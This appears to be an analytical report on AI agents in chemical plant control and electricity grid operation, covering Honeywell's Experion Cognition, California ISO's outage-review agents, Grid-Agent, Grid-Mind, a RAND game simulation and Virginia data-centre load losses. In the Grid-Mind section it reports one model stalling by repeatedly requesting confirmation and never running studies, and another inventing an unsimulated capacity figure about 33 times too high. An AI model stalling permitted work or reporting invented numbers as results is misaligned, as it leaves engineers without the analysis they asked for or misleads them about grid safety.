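The controllers at ENEOS, Fadhili and Big West mostly work while a plant is running roughly as intended, but Honeywell is trying to automate what operators do when it isn't. Its first large demonstration was in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, where the petrochemical company Borouge makes plastics. In January 2026 Borouge announced that a trial on live production had succeeded, and in June Honeywell introduced the product, Experion Cognition.

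Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes a system with three kinds of software agent that look for problems. One detects sensors that have frozen or drifted but still give believable readings, another uses machine learning to find unusual patterns across the process, and a third applies fixed rules. When an agent recognises a situation, the system can guide the operator through a response or carry out approved actions by itself.

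In the water tank example, the gauge is stuck at 5.8 metres while the pump runs at full speed. The flow meter readings indicate that the water has risen 0.6 metres in an hour, to 6.4 metres. A sensor agent could detect the conflict and substitute the calculated level for the gauge reading, so that the controller slows the pump. Control Global reports that Honeywell's system can make this kind of substitution automatically. But if the faulty instrument is a flow meter, the agent replaces a correct reading with a wrong level.

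These agents use a small language model that reads the plant's written procedures and turns them into automated instructions, or interviews engineers where no procedure exists. Experts at the plant check every response before operators can use it. The agents differ from both learned controllers like Yokogawa's and language models that improvise with tools. Colin Hams, who manages the product at Honeywell, said the company did not let the AI generate responses during operation because it could hallucinate. Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the same conference, states that Honeywell's control environment has no access to the safety controller by default. A wrong response could therefore upset the process but should not be able to disable the emergency shutdown.

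The published results from Ruwais are weaker than the descriptions of the system. Borouge said the trial indicated potential for up to 20 per cent more efficiency, 20 per cent less downtime and up to 15 per cent lower operating costs. Borouge is developing the system with its supplier, and it published these projections without a comparison with normal operation. Honeywell (2026) reports that the platform predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead "in multiple pilots". That figure is not specific to Borouge, and Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making* had already given it for an earlier Honeywell product, which Chevron and TotalEnergies tested. Neither Borouge nor Honeywell said how many actions the agents had taken at Ruwais without an operator.

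### Why abnormal conditions are harder

An optimiser, such as a controller that saves steam, gets constant feedback, and engineers can compare thousands of hours of operation with and without it. Plants are designed to make dangerous upsets rare, so an agent that handles them has few examples to learn from, and engineers have few chances to test it.

TotalEnergies' refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, shows how few events the evidence comes from. Honeywell's software warns operators there when the steam supply is about to drop. A drop can stop a compressor and shut down a unit called a delayed coker, but with enough warning, operators can cut steam to less important equipment and keep the compressor running. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports that the software predicted five pressure drops, on average 12 minutes ahead. It does not mention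 missed drops or false alarms. Even five correct warnings out of five would be weak evidence, because a system that catches only 55 per cent of drops has a one-in-twenty chance of catching five in a row. The team had tested the software on a single event for another task, steam-cleaning heater tubes.

At the Port Arthur refinery in the US, the AI advises and the operators decide what to do. By June 2026 they had acted on at least two of its alerts. Thomas Klein, a control engineer at the refinery, presented the results and said the site had dropped one of the four uses. The model predicted the level in the coker's drums with 75 per cent accuracy, but the decision to switch drums also depended on conditions the model did not include, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). An operator can take those conditions into account,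 but an agent that acted on the prediction alone would have switched drums at the wrong time.

Doing nothing is also less safe during an upset than during routine optimisation. An optimiser that is unsure can hold the last setpoint and lose a little money, but an agent facing a possible loss of steam must risk either interrupting production needlessly or failing to prevent an outage. Suppose cutting off some steam users costs $50,000 and reliably prevents an outage costing $2 million. Acting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an outage is above 1 in 40, so an agent that minimises expected cost would often interrupt production when no outage was coming. Even if each interruption was reasonable given the odds, operators might well switch the agent off after ten false alarms.

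Honeywell argues for automation because people also do badly in these conditions. Hams said an operator can oversee hundreds of variables while a plant is steady but can actively follow only three to five during an upset. Manual interventions can meanwhile rise from a few an hour to hundreds. This is a good reason to want help, but it also weakens supervision as a safeguard, because the operator has the least attention to spare for the agent's actions when those actions matter most.

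Approved procedures work best for events that someone foresaw. Later in 2026, Borouge had to halt some of its units after debris from drone attacks fell on them, Argus Media reported. Argus did not describe any role for AI, and ordinary operating data would not have prepared a model for such an event. Training can at least keep people ready for more familiar upsets. Big West's operators use offline copies of the AI models to practise handling simulated losses of cooling and sudden changes in feed, and they compete for the best economic result.

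## Language-model agents in electricity grid operation

A mistake at one substation can cause a regional blackout, because when a power line is lost, the electricity it carried shifts almost at once onto other lines. Grid operators automated their fastest tasks long ago and left most of the rest to people. Some operators and several laboratories are now trying language-model agents on the slower work of studying the grid and preparing decisions. None of the systems described below switches equipment on a live grid by itself.

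### What a control room does every few minutes

Generation has to match demand at every moment. If demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its target, which is 60 hertz in North America. Automatic generation control corrects the imbalance without human approval, by signalling some power stations every few seconds to raise or lower their output. Other equipment also acts without approval, and faster. Voltage regulators adjust each generator continuously, and protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second.

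People do much of the work of operating the grid. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), written for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, describes this work. A control room receives thousands of measurements every few seconds. Software uses them to estimate the state of the whole network, then calculates what would happen if each important line, transformer or generator failed, which is called contingency analysis. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, requires such an assessment at least every 30 minutes, and most control rooms run one every five. On the western US grid, a single run can cover more than 9,000 possible failures.

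Suppose 100 megawatts (MW) flow from a power station to a city over two identical lines, each rated at 80 MW. Each line carries 50 MW, which is within its rating. But if either line fails, the other has to carry all 100 MW, or 125 per cent of its rating. Relays may then disconnect that line as well. Contingency analysis therefore marks the loss of either line as harmful before either fails. The two lines together can safely deliver only 80 MW, although their ratings add up to 160 MW.

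Experienced operators estimate in their heads how much load a line will carry if a parallel line is lost, but the estimate can be off because real networks have more than two paths. Anderson and colleagues describe a simulated network in which two parallel lines each run at about 70 per cent of their limit. An operator would expect the loss of one to load the other to 140 per cent of its limit. The software calculated just under 135 per cent, presumably because some of the power took other routes.

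When the analysis shows a problem, operators first try free remedies, such as switching in equipment that supports the voltage, and then remedies that cost money. In the two-line case, they could ask the power station to produce 20 MW less and a generator inside the city to produce 20 MW more. They cut off customers only as a last resort. If time allows, operators test the plan in the software before acting on it. They have about 15 minutes to correct the most serious kind of violation, one that could spread across the region. They do much of the work by telephone with field crews and other control centres.

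Researchers have proposed AI methods for contingency analysis since the 1970s, but Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few, if any, had reached a utility's control room. The main obstacle was that operators keep changing the network's layout by switching lines in and out, so a model trained on past layouts may not fit the current one. A language-model agent can avoid this obstacle by using a conventional solver to calculate the flows for the current layout.

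### Agents that prepare decisions

The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) uses language-model agents every day. It runs most of California's grid and is the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, so it oversees the region's other operators and can refuse their planned outages. Owners of lines and power stations ask it for permission to take equipment out of service. If the two-line route is due to carry 70 MW that day, one line could carry the flow while a crew repairs the other, but at 100 MW it could not.

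The California ISO receives more than 500 new outage requests a day for power stations and 200 for transmission equipment. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes the agents that handle them. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the software company that built the system with the California ISO. Every night, one agent reviews more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. It checks how each outage is modelled and how it would affect the market, compares it with past outages and flags anything unusual. A second agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and raises an alert if conditions change. Khuhro calls some of the agents autonomous, meaning that they start analyses on their own. Human reviewers still make the final decision on each request.

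Staff spend about 40 hours reviewing the requests for each day of outages. The agents' eight minutes can't be compared directly with those 40 hours, because staff still have to review the requests after the agents finish, and Khuhro doesn't say how much work remains. He also gives no error rate. Suppose 20 of 500 requests have a serious problem and the agents flag 18 of them. The other two would look as routine to reviewers as the 480 sound requests. Reviewers with little time will look hardest at the flagged requests, especially if the agents have a good record.

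Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has two efforts under way in which agents make recommendations and people decide whether to act on them. In one, agents use conventional power-flow solvers and follow the steps an operator would take. They look for overloads, find a correction, then run contingency analysis on it. The other is a partnership with Amazon Web Services to develop tools for emergency decisions, such as where to shut off power during a wildfire. These tools combine a language model with explicit knowledge of the grid's physics to reduce the model's errors. Researchers will test them in PNNL's operations centre, according to the laboratory's announcement, which the trade site AZoM carried in July 2026.

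The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, won a federal award in July 2026 for what it calls a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine", aimed at local distribution networks. The trade magazine POWER describes nearly all the awards in that round as first-phase projects, meant to test whether an idea works.

Another project from the same round comes closer to operating equipment. Siemens Energy and its partners, including the municipal utility in Orlando, Florida, are building software that looks for switching actions to relieve congested lines and ranks them by risk. Siemens Energy does not describe the software as a language model. Operators would review every recommendation before acting on it.

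| System | Task | Advises or acts | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California ISO and OATI | Checking outage requests, finding procedures, raising alerts | Advises | Daily use |
| PNNL's solver-calling agents | Finding overloads and testing corrections | Advises | Research |
| PNNL and Amazon Web Services | Sorting information and suggesting responses in emergencies | Advises | Laboratory tests |
| EPRI's agent project | Work on distribution networks | Not stated | First-phase research |
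| Siemens Energy and partners | Ranking switching actions | Advises | First-phase research |

### Grid-Agent: repairing a simulated network

Researchers have let agents go further in simulation. Grid-Agent, from the University of Toronto and Concordia University, tries to clear overloads, bad voltages and disconnections without human help. Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, divide the work among five software agents:

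1. The first reads the network data and lists everything outside its limits.
2. A planner, which is a language model, receives the list and the permitted actions, and writes a plan as a series of structured commands.
3. An executor applies the commands to a copy of the network and runs a power-flow solver, which calculates the resulting voltages and flows.
4. A validator checks whether the violations have gone and whether new ones have appeared. If the plan has failed, it restores the copy and asks for another.
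5. The last agent writes an explanation for people to read.

The planner can open or close switches, use batteries or cut demand, and is instructed to try them in that order. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on three standard networks, the largest with 69 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect). Of the seven scenarios they named, the hardest had 29 simultaneous violations, and another had a fault that cut off 13 buses.

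Four of the six language models tested as planner resolved every scenario. The two smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, succeeded 63 and 44 per cent of the time. Neither percentage matches a whole number of successes out of seven scenarios, so the team must have repeated some scenarios or used others, and the number of runs behind the perfect scores is unclear. Average times ranged from under 6 seconds for the fastest model to more than 16 for the two largest. All six models date from 2025, and today's models would probably fail less often.

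The scenarios are also easier than a real emergency because Grid-Agent can add up to a set number of batteries at whichever buses would benefit, while a control room can use only those already installed. Zhang and colleagues compared language models with one another and left the comparison with conventional optimisers for later work, so the results don't show that an agent does better than operators' existing software. They describe the system as exploratory rather than ready for production.

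Its rollback would also protect a real grid less than a simulated one. Restoring a simulated network undoes a bad plan completely because nothing has happened outside the computer. On a real grid, if an agent opened one of the two lines to the city and the other then tripped, closing the first line again would not bring back the second, and the 100 MW might overload the reclosed line.

### Grid-Mind: choosing the right tool

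Grid-Mind is an agent for planning studies, which engineers carry out long before equipment is built. Given a typed request to connect, for example, a 50 MW data centre at a certain bus, it works out which simulations to run and reports whether the network could take the connection. It controls nothing. In *Grid-Mind*, Shamseldein (2026) tested the agent on 50 requests on a standard 118-bus network, with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model. The agent correctly extracted all the request details that the test scored, and chose the right tool in 42 of the 50 cases (84 per cent).

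Most of the eight errors were overcautious: the agent requested more information when it already had enough. In a small trial with GPT-4o, the model received eight complete requests but kept requesting confirmation and never ran the study. Such errors waste time but don't endanger a grid. Choosing the right tool also doesn't guarantee the right answer, and Shamseldein has not yet checked the agent's numerical results against the reference studies that utilities use on large networks.

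During development, a different model, DeepSeek-R1, was asked how much load bus 14 could take. It answered about 127 MW without running a simulation. The simulated limit was 3.9 MW, so the answer was about 33 times too high. It was plausible, and nothing in its wording would have warned an engineer that it was wrong.

Shamseldein responded by taking such questions away from the language model. A simple classifier sends any question it recognises as being about capacity straight to a search tool. The tool tests the middle of a range, discards the half that can't contain the limit, and repeats. Starting with a range of 0 to 500 MW, it narrows the answer to within 1 MW in nine rounds. A separate filter checks answers for numbers that did not come from a simulation and adds a warning if it finds any.

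Whether these defences work is still uncertain. Shamseldein tested two models on eight capacity questions each, with and without the defences, and found no invented numbers either way, so the tests couldn't show the defences stopping an error. Because the filter relies on fixed patterns of words, it could also miss a guess that is phrased unusually.

Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, turn the same lesson into a general rule that an agent should report a number only if a trusted solver produced it and it passed an explicit check. The language model interprets the request, chooses tools and explains the result, but does not do the physical calculations. Following this rule, their agent for diagnosing contingencies repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced the total number of violations by 52 per cent. A solver can show that a proposed repair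 fails, as it could for the power-flow solutions in Google's AlphaEvolve work, but that does not produce a repair that works.

### What a physics check catches

In the two-line example, suppose an agent receives a request to take line 2 out of service for maintenance and writes a command to open it. The command names a real breaker, has the right format and comes from an account with permission to switch that breaker. Software that checks only these things will accept the command, and line 1 will then carry 125 per cent of its rating.

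A power-flow solver catches the mistake by applying the command to a model of the network. Between the same two points, power divides according to each line's reactance, a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current. To a good approximation,

flow on line 1 = total flow × x<sub>2</sub> ÷ (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)

where x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are the two reactances. With equal lines each carries 50 MW. If line 2 had twice the reactance of line 1, line 1 would carry 67 MW and line 2 would carry 33. With line 2 open, line 1 carries everything in either case. The solver reports 100 MW on an 80 MW line, the check rejects the command, and the agent has to look for another plan, such as moving 20 MW of generation into the city first.

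### What it misses when the data are stale

The solver calculates flows from the network data it is given. Suppose those data are ten minutes old and demand has since risen by 3 MW a minute. The solver calculates that line 1 would carry 70 MW, or 88 per cent of its rating, and approves the command. The calculation is correct for the old data, but the real line would carry 100 MW, which is above its rating.

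A check can allow for this by assuming that the flow has grown as fast as it plausibly could. If *F* is the recorded flow, *r* the fastest plausible rise in MW a minute and *t* the age of the data in minutes, the command should pass only when

*F* + *r* × *t* ≤ 80

The left side comes to 100 when *F* is 70, *r* is 3 and *t* is 10, so the command fails. If the 70 MW reading were one minute old, the total would be 73 and the command would pass. Fresher data therefore help prevent accidents and also let the agent approve safe actions that it would otherwise have to refuse.

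An out-of-date switch position is harder to allow for. Suppose a crew has opened a third identical line that ran beside the other two, but the model still shows it as closed. The model divides the 100 MW among three lines, at 33 MW each. With line 2 open, it calculates 50 MW on each of the remaining two, and the check passes comfortably. In reality, only line 1 is left, and it carries all 100 MW.

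Operators have rules of thumb for catching this. Anderson and colleagues mention checking whether a line that shows no flow is really open, and whether the power entering a substation equals the power leaving it. In this example, the model calculates 33 MW on each line, while the meters read 50, 50 and 0. Software can make the same comparison, and control rooms already use such software to estimate the state of the network. The comparison fails if the meter readings are as old as the switch position, because the readings then match the model even though both differ from the current state of the grid.

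Human review can make the simulation behind a recommendation more out of date. If an operator takes ten minutes to approve the recommendation, the simulation is ten minutes older and may no longer match the state of the grid. Repeating the check with new measurements immediately before the breaker opens is safer.

Even with perfect data, ordinary contingency analysis would miss some dangers because it calculates only the steady state after a change. According to Anderson and colleagues, it assumes that the grid reaches that state without dangerous swings, and it generally doesn't follow a cascade in which one overloaded line trips and then overloads the next. Operators have separate tools for some of these dangers, but they are much less common and need detailed models and a lot of computing. An agent that calls only a power-flow solver has the same limitations as the solver. It may also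 check only the first step of a plan. In the example, opening line 2 leaves the city dependent on a single line, and a check of that step alone would not show what happens if the remaining line fails.

### NERC's 2024 paper and the two years since

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It treated AI mainly as support for operators, who would remain responsible for decisions, and discussed risks such as poor data and models whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Grid operators were similarly cautious. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois, had been experimenting with AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also published that November, listed five needs that had to be met before the technology could succeed. ERCOT, which operates most of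 the Texas grid, still presented machine learning as a source of insights and recommendations for its staff in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

By mid-2026 the California ISO was using agents daily. People there still make the final decision, as envisaged in NERC's paper. But while a forecasting model only gives operators another number to consider, an agent that reviews outage requests also influences which requests they consider.

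The industry has only begun to agree on how to judge such systems. In August 2026, EPRI launched SAFERai.power, an initiative to produce a common risk framework, templates for documenting evidence and an open-source assessment tool (EPRI, 2026). The framework will define levels of autonomy and the safeguards for different uses. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC and PJM among the founding members, along with large utilities and two suppliers of AI technology, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The suppliers are useful members because they know how their systems fail, but they also have an interest in a test their products can pass.

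As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). Only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry. NERC's binding security standards cover AI with access to important grid systems, but they are hard to apply to models that change often.

### The case for using agents

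Control room operators have more data and more unfamiliar situations to handle than their predecessors did, often with less experience, according to an EPRI researcher on the industry panel that Khuhro describes. An agent that finds the right procedure in seconds rather than minutes helps most on a difficult night with a new operator on shift. The California ISO reports time savings of this kind.

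Agents could also help operators study more of what might go wrong. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory told a federal summit in July 2026 that uncertainty about demand, generation and weather produces billions of plausible scenarios, of which operators examine only a few. Even studying every pair of equipment failures can take too long. A grid with 9,000 pieces of equipment has about 40 million such pairs, which would take about 16 days to study at a rate of 9,000 every five minutes.

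Hamann proposes using a different kind of AI, a model trained on voltages and power flows that predicts the outcome without solving each case from scratch. He reported speedups of up to a thousandfold on some studies, which would cut the 16 days to about 23 minutes. Such a model will make some errors, so a conventional solver should recalculate the worst cases it finds. A language-model agent could choose which scenarios to test. For example, it might read in a maintenance log that two lines share a damaged tower and have the solver simulate losing both at once.

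Data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, according to the PNNL announcement that AZoM carried. In it, Todd Hay, an engineer at the laboratory, argues that people can't work at the speed of data centres and therefore need automated tools and decision support. He is plainly right that people are too slow, but a language model that takes 6 or 16 seconds is also hundreds of times too slow, which weakens speed as a reason to use one. Relays, batteries and conventional control loops have to handle changes that fast, and an agent can only help people set them up beforehand.

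### Why operators are cautious

Many US operators came to the control room from line crews or from running reactors on naval vessels. Anderson and colleagues describe them as sceptical of new technology and insistent on tools that behave consistently. Language models have trouble behaving consistently. Grid-Mind passed 49 of 56 test conversations in one run and 55 of the same 56 in another on the same day. The conditions differed, and Shamseldein warns against comparing the scores directly, but an operator would still want to know what performance to expect.

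Operators at the panel asked how anyone would discover that a model had missed a critical event. The panellists advised comparing the AI with established methods, validating it separately for each use and area, and keeping people as a backup. The first two suggestions are sound, but human backup works only if people can notice the event without relying on the AI, for example through conventional alarms or a contingency analysis that runs regardless of what the agent recommends. The California ISO could also estimate how often the agent misses something by checking a random sample of the requests it did not flag.

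Retraining an agent on its own work raises a similar concern. Zhang and colleagues designed Grid-Agent to collect its successful repairs and use them to retrain its language model. The panel opposed this kind of retraining in live operation, where staff need to reproduce and validate a tool's behaviour before they rely on it. A repair that worked in one network layout may also cause harm in another.

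Published tests do little to settle these doubts, because they involve dozens of cases on networks of up to 118 buses, while a real transmission grid has thousands. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed agents in power systems and three other fields. It found the same gap between benchmarks and operational needs in each field, as well as inadequate arrangements for human oversight.

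For now, operators lose little by deciding for themselves whether to carry out an agent's plan. They have 15 minutes to respond to a serious violation, so an agent that produces a plan in 16 seconds leaves them more than 14 minutes to read it, compare it with the latest measurements and rerun the simulation. They would have less time for each plan if one operator had to judge dozens at once, and control room staff might then be tempted to let the agent carry out the routine ones.

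## Many automated systems on one grid: a RAND simulation and the Virginia load loss of 2024

Power companies, electricity suppliers and large customers own most of the automatic equipment on a grid and set it up for their own purposes. The grid's control room does not run this equipment, whether or not AI agents advise the control room. Even when each system works as its owner intended, the systems can work badly together. RAND, a US research institute, has simulated this problem with AI users on an imaginary grid. The problem occurred on a real grid in Virginia in 2024, when conventional equipment at data centres removed about 1,500 MW of demand without warning.

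### How RAND's game works

At RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted a game-theory model from 2020 to study what happens as more companies on a grid adopt AI. The game has two kinds of player. Generators decide how much electricity to produce, and load aggregators, which supply groups of customers, decide how much demand to take on. Their payoffs are

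generator: −(αP² + βP) − λ × |mismatch|

aggregator: U(P) − λ × |mismatch|

Here P is the player's own power, α and β set a generator's costs, and U is the benefit an aggregator gets from supplying P. The mismatch is total demand, including losses in the lines, minus total generation. Every player loses λ for each megawatt of mismatch, no matter who caused it. If λ is 10 and one generator leaves the grid 5 MW short, every player loses 50.

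Tapia and colleagues measured the whole grid's welfare as the sum of the aggregators' benefits minus the generators' costs and a single penalty for the mismatch. When one player changes its power, its own payoff and this total change by the same amount. In this model, a change that benefits the player making it therefore always benefits the whole grid, so any lasting harm must have another cause.

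In each round, the simulation picks one player at random to reconsider its power, while the others stay as they are. Some players lose their network connection at random and can't change anything. The rest choose among their options with probabilities proportional to

exp(T × payoff)

A higher T makes a player more likely to choose the best option. If T × payoff is 3 higher for one of two options, the player picks the worse one about 5 per cent of the time.

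Tapia and colleagues represented AI in the simulation as an advantage that some players had over others, without including any actual AI system. They tested four such advantages one at a time.

| Advantage | What it gives players with AI | Result as AI spread |
|---|---|---|
| Wider choice | They consider every possible power level, while others consider only levels near their current one | Welfare rose faster, but more runs later fell to a poor level |
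| Speed | They get more turns | Stable |
| Reliability | They are half as likely to lose their connection | Stable |
| Accuracy | They have a higher T, so they choose the best option more often | Stable |

### Why a wider choice made things worse

The team ran each case 50 times for 1,000 rounds, with the number of AI users of each kind rising from one to about a dozen. When only a few users had the wider choice, welfare climbed to its maximum, close to zero on the model's scale, and stayed there. As more users had it, welfare climbed faster, but it later fell towards about −4.5 million in a growing number of runs. In the team's copy of the original model, no run that settled at that level recovered.

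The falls began with mistakes. Players without AI kept the grid steady because their mistakes were small. Suppose a generator is producing 50 MW and could produce anything from 0 to 200 MW. A player without AI might consider only 45 to 55 MW, so its worst mistake would be 5 MW, which the next player could easily offset. A player with AI could jump to 200 MW, and the next player might be unable to offset the 150 MW error or might make another mistake.

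This result depends on AI users making mistakes as often as everyone else. Tapia and colleagues did not report a test that combined wider choice with better accuracy, though a company buying AI would presumably want both. In the speed test, all players could consider only nearby power levels, and the reliability and accuracy tests appear to have had the same restriction. This probably explains much of the stability in these tests, since no player could make a large mistake.

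When the team restricted AI users to nearby levels as well, the falls stopped, but welfare settled at about −970,000, far below the average of about −15,000 in the successful runs with a few unrestricted AI users. A range somewhere between nearby levels and no restriction might do better.

The authors stress that their findings apply to one algorithm, programmed one way with one set of parameters. They also could not fully reproduce the results of the 2020 model. Their copy already drifted to the poor level before they gave any player an AI advantage. In that original version, every player considers every power level, so it resembles a grid on which everyone has the wider choice. RAND notes that its working papers may not have gone through peer review.

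The model also has no power lines that overload and no cascading failures, so a fall in welfare does not represent a blackout. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, limits on the actions open to AI, and keeping it out of critical positions. Their simulation gives some support to limiting actions but none to human oversight, because no player in it had a person checking the AI's choices.

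### Two generators stuck at the wrong split

A Nash equilibrium is an arrangement in which no player can gain by changing its own action alone. Tapia and colleagues suggest that the poor level in their simulation may be one, but say it could also result from the starting conditions and parameters. The following illustration, which is not a RAND result, shows how an arrangement can be both stable and poor.

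Two generators supply 100 MW between them. Producing P megawatts costs 0.01P² at the first and 0.02P² at the second. If each produces 50 MW, the costs are 25 and 50, for a total of 75. The cheapest split is 66.7 MW from the first and 33.3 MW from the second, which costs about 66.7 in total.

Suppose each generator also pays a penalty of 3 for every megawatt of mismatch. If the second cuts its output by 1 MW, it saves 1.98 but pays a penalty of 3. If the first raises its output by 1 MW, it spends another 1.01 and also pays the penalty. Neither will change its output alone, although making both changes together would save 0.97 with no mismatch. The deadlock holds whenever the penalty exceeds 2 per MW, because the second generator saves at most 2 for each megawatt it cuts.

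A penalty of 1.5 would break the deadlock. The second generator would cut its output to 37.5 MW, and the first would then have reason to raise its output to 62.5 MW, for a total cost of about 67.2. But until the first generator responded, the grid would be 12.5 MW short. The penalty keeps supply matched to demand, but it also makes it harder for the generators to reach a cheaper split of output.

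Real grid operators avoid this problem by centrally calculating the cheapest way to divide production among generators and telling each one how much to produce. In 2024 nobody centrally coordinated the backup-power settings at Virginia's data centres.

### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, as they should. Utilities set many lines to reconnect automatically, because a fault such as a lightning strike often disappears once the power is off. This line reconnected three times from each end, each time to the same short circuit. The first reconnection happened at both ends together, so the area had six voltage dips, counting the one from the original fault, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering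 Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal during the dips.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration in milliseconds | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | Failure of the arrester |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | First reconnection, both ends |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | Second reconnection, one end |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | Second reconnection, other end |
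| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | Third reconnection, one end |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | Third reconnection, other end |

Data centres protect their computers from such dips with uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs). The sites in Virginia responded in several ways:

1. When the voltage dropped, a battery-based UPS switched the computers to its batteries at once, so they kept running.
2. When the voltage recovered, usually within milliseconds, the UPS switched them back to the grid.
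3. Some sites had a spinning flywheel instead of batteries. It supplied power while a diesel engine started, and staff typically have to return such a site to the grid by hand.
4. Some sites also had a control that counted dips. Typically, at the third dip within a minute, it moved the site to backup power and kept it there until staff reconnected it.

About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip, 15.9 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. Smaller losses brought the total to about 1,500 MW, all of it at data centres. No utility equipment disconnected these customers.

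Ordinary protection systems, not AI, disconnected the Virginia load, using voltage thresholds, timers and counters set by data-centre owners and their suppliers. NERC did not report how much of the load was running AI.

The protection kept the computers in the buildings working, but generation on the grid suddenly exceeded demand. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz (Hz) and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators switched off equipment that supports it. None of this was dangerous, but NERC warned that the risk would grow with the size of the load.

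Either the data centres or the utility could have prevented most of the loss. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that some data centres have since set their counters to ignore dips shorter than six cycles of the alternating current, or 100 milliseconds. All six dips were shorter than that, so none would have counted. Or the utility could have waited more than a minute before the second reconnection. If the later gaps had stayed the same, no minute would then have contained three dips.

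### Larger losses in 2025 and 2026

It happened again in Virginia on 17 February 2025, when a fault with several voltage dips disconnected about 1,500 MW of load by PJM's count and 1,800 MW by Cheerla's. Most of that load also disconnected after the third dip. Other events were harder to explain. In May 2025 one Virginia site shed about a fifth of its load when the voltage fell to 72 per cent of normal for 67 milliseconds. In June it shed all of its load when the voltage fell only to 75 per cent, for 75 milliseconds. The owner may have changed the settings in between, or the dips may have differed in ways other than depth and duration.

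The largest loss came on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line. Relays cleared this fault correctly too, but 2,970 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power. The drop in load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave the grid. PJM put the total at about 3,800 MW, somewhat less than the sum of the two losses, and did not explain the difference. Its operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

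Engineers disagree about the underlying cause. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, rejected that explanation for the 2024 event in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a personal commentary in Power Magazine. He blamed the failure to coordinate the utility's protection scheme with the data centres'.

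Evidence supports both explanations. In 2024 most sites stayed connected, or came back, until the reconnections set off their counters, so coordination was the main problem. In 2026 nearly 3,000 MW disconnected after a single fault, which looks more like sensitivity. The second wave was another coordination failure, this time between data centres, and a planner who studied each site separately would have missed it.

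Planners can look for such interactions by simulating all the sites together, but the simulations may be wrong. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents and found no case of anyone finalising a model of a particular data centre before successfully testing it on a new disturbance. In one comparison, a standard model with default settings was off by 112 per cent in predicting a data centre's current during a deep voltage dip.

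### Power swings from AI training

AI training can change a grid's load abruptly even when nothing on the grid has failed. The GPUs in a training job work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains that each GPU draws close to its maximum power while computing and can fall almost to idle during the regular pauses to exchange results. These swings result from the training method, not from any decision by an AI about electricity.

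*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives figures for NVIDIA's H100, a GPU that draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle. With 100,000 of them and 10 per cent losses in the power supplies, the swing is

100,000 × (700 − 100) ÷ 0.9 = 66.7 million watts, or 66.7 MW

This assumes that every GPU swings fully and at the same moment. NERC has warned of larger swings, in which a big data centre's demand drops by 300 MW within moments and returns just as suddenly, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*.

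The frequency of the power swings matters as well as their size. Parts of a grid have natural frequencies at which small repeated pushes build up into large oscillations. Choukse and colleagues measured power swings during AI training mostly between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Regions joined by long lines can oscillate against each other below 1 Hz, and neighbouring generators can do so at roughly 1 to 2.5 Hz. Large turbine shafts have natural frequencies from about 7 Hz upwards, so faster variations in load could make them oscillate and eventually crack.

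Only part of a swing acts at its basic rhythm. If a job computes for a fraction *d* of each cycle, the wave at that rhythm has an amplitude of

(2 × swing ÷ π) × sin(π*d*)

For a swing of 66.7 MW and a *d* of 0.8, this comes to about 25 MW. Southern Company, a large utility group, limits such variations to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, so this job would need smoothing before it could run there.

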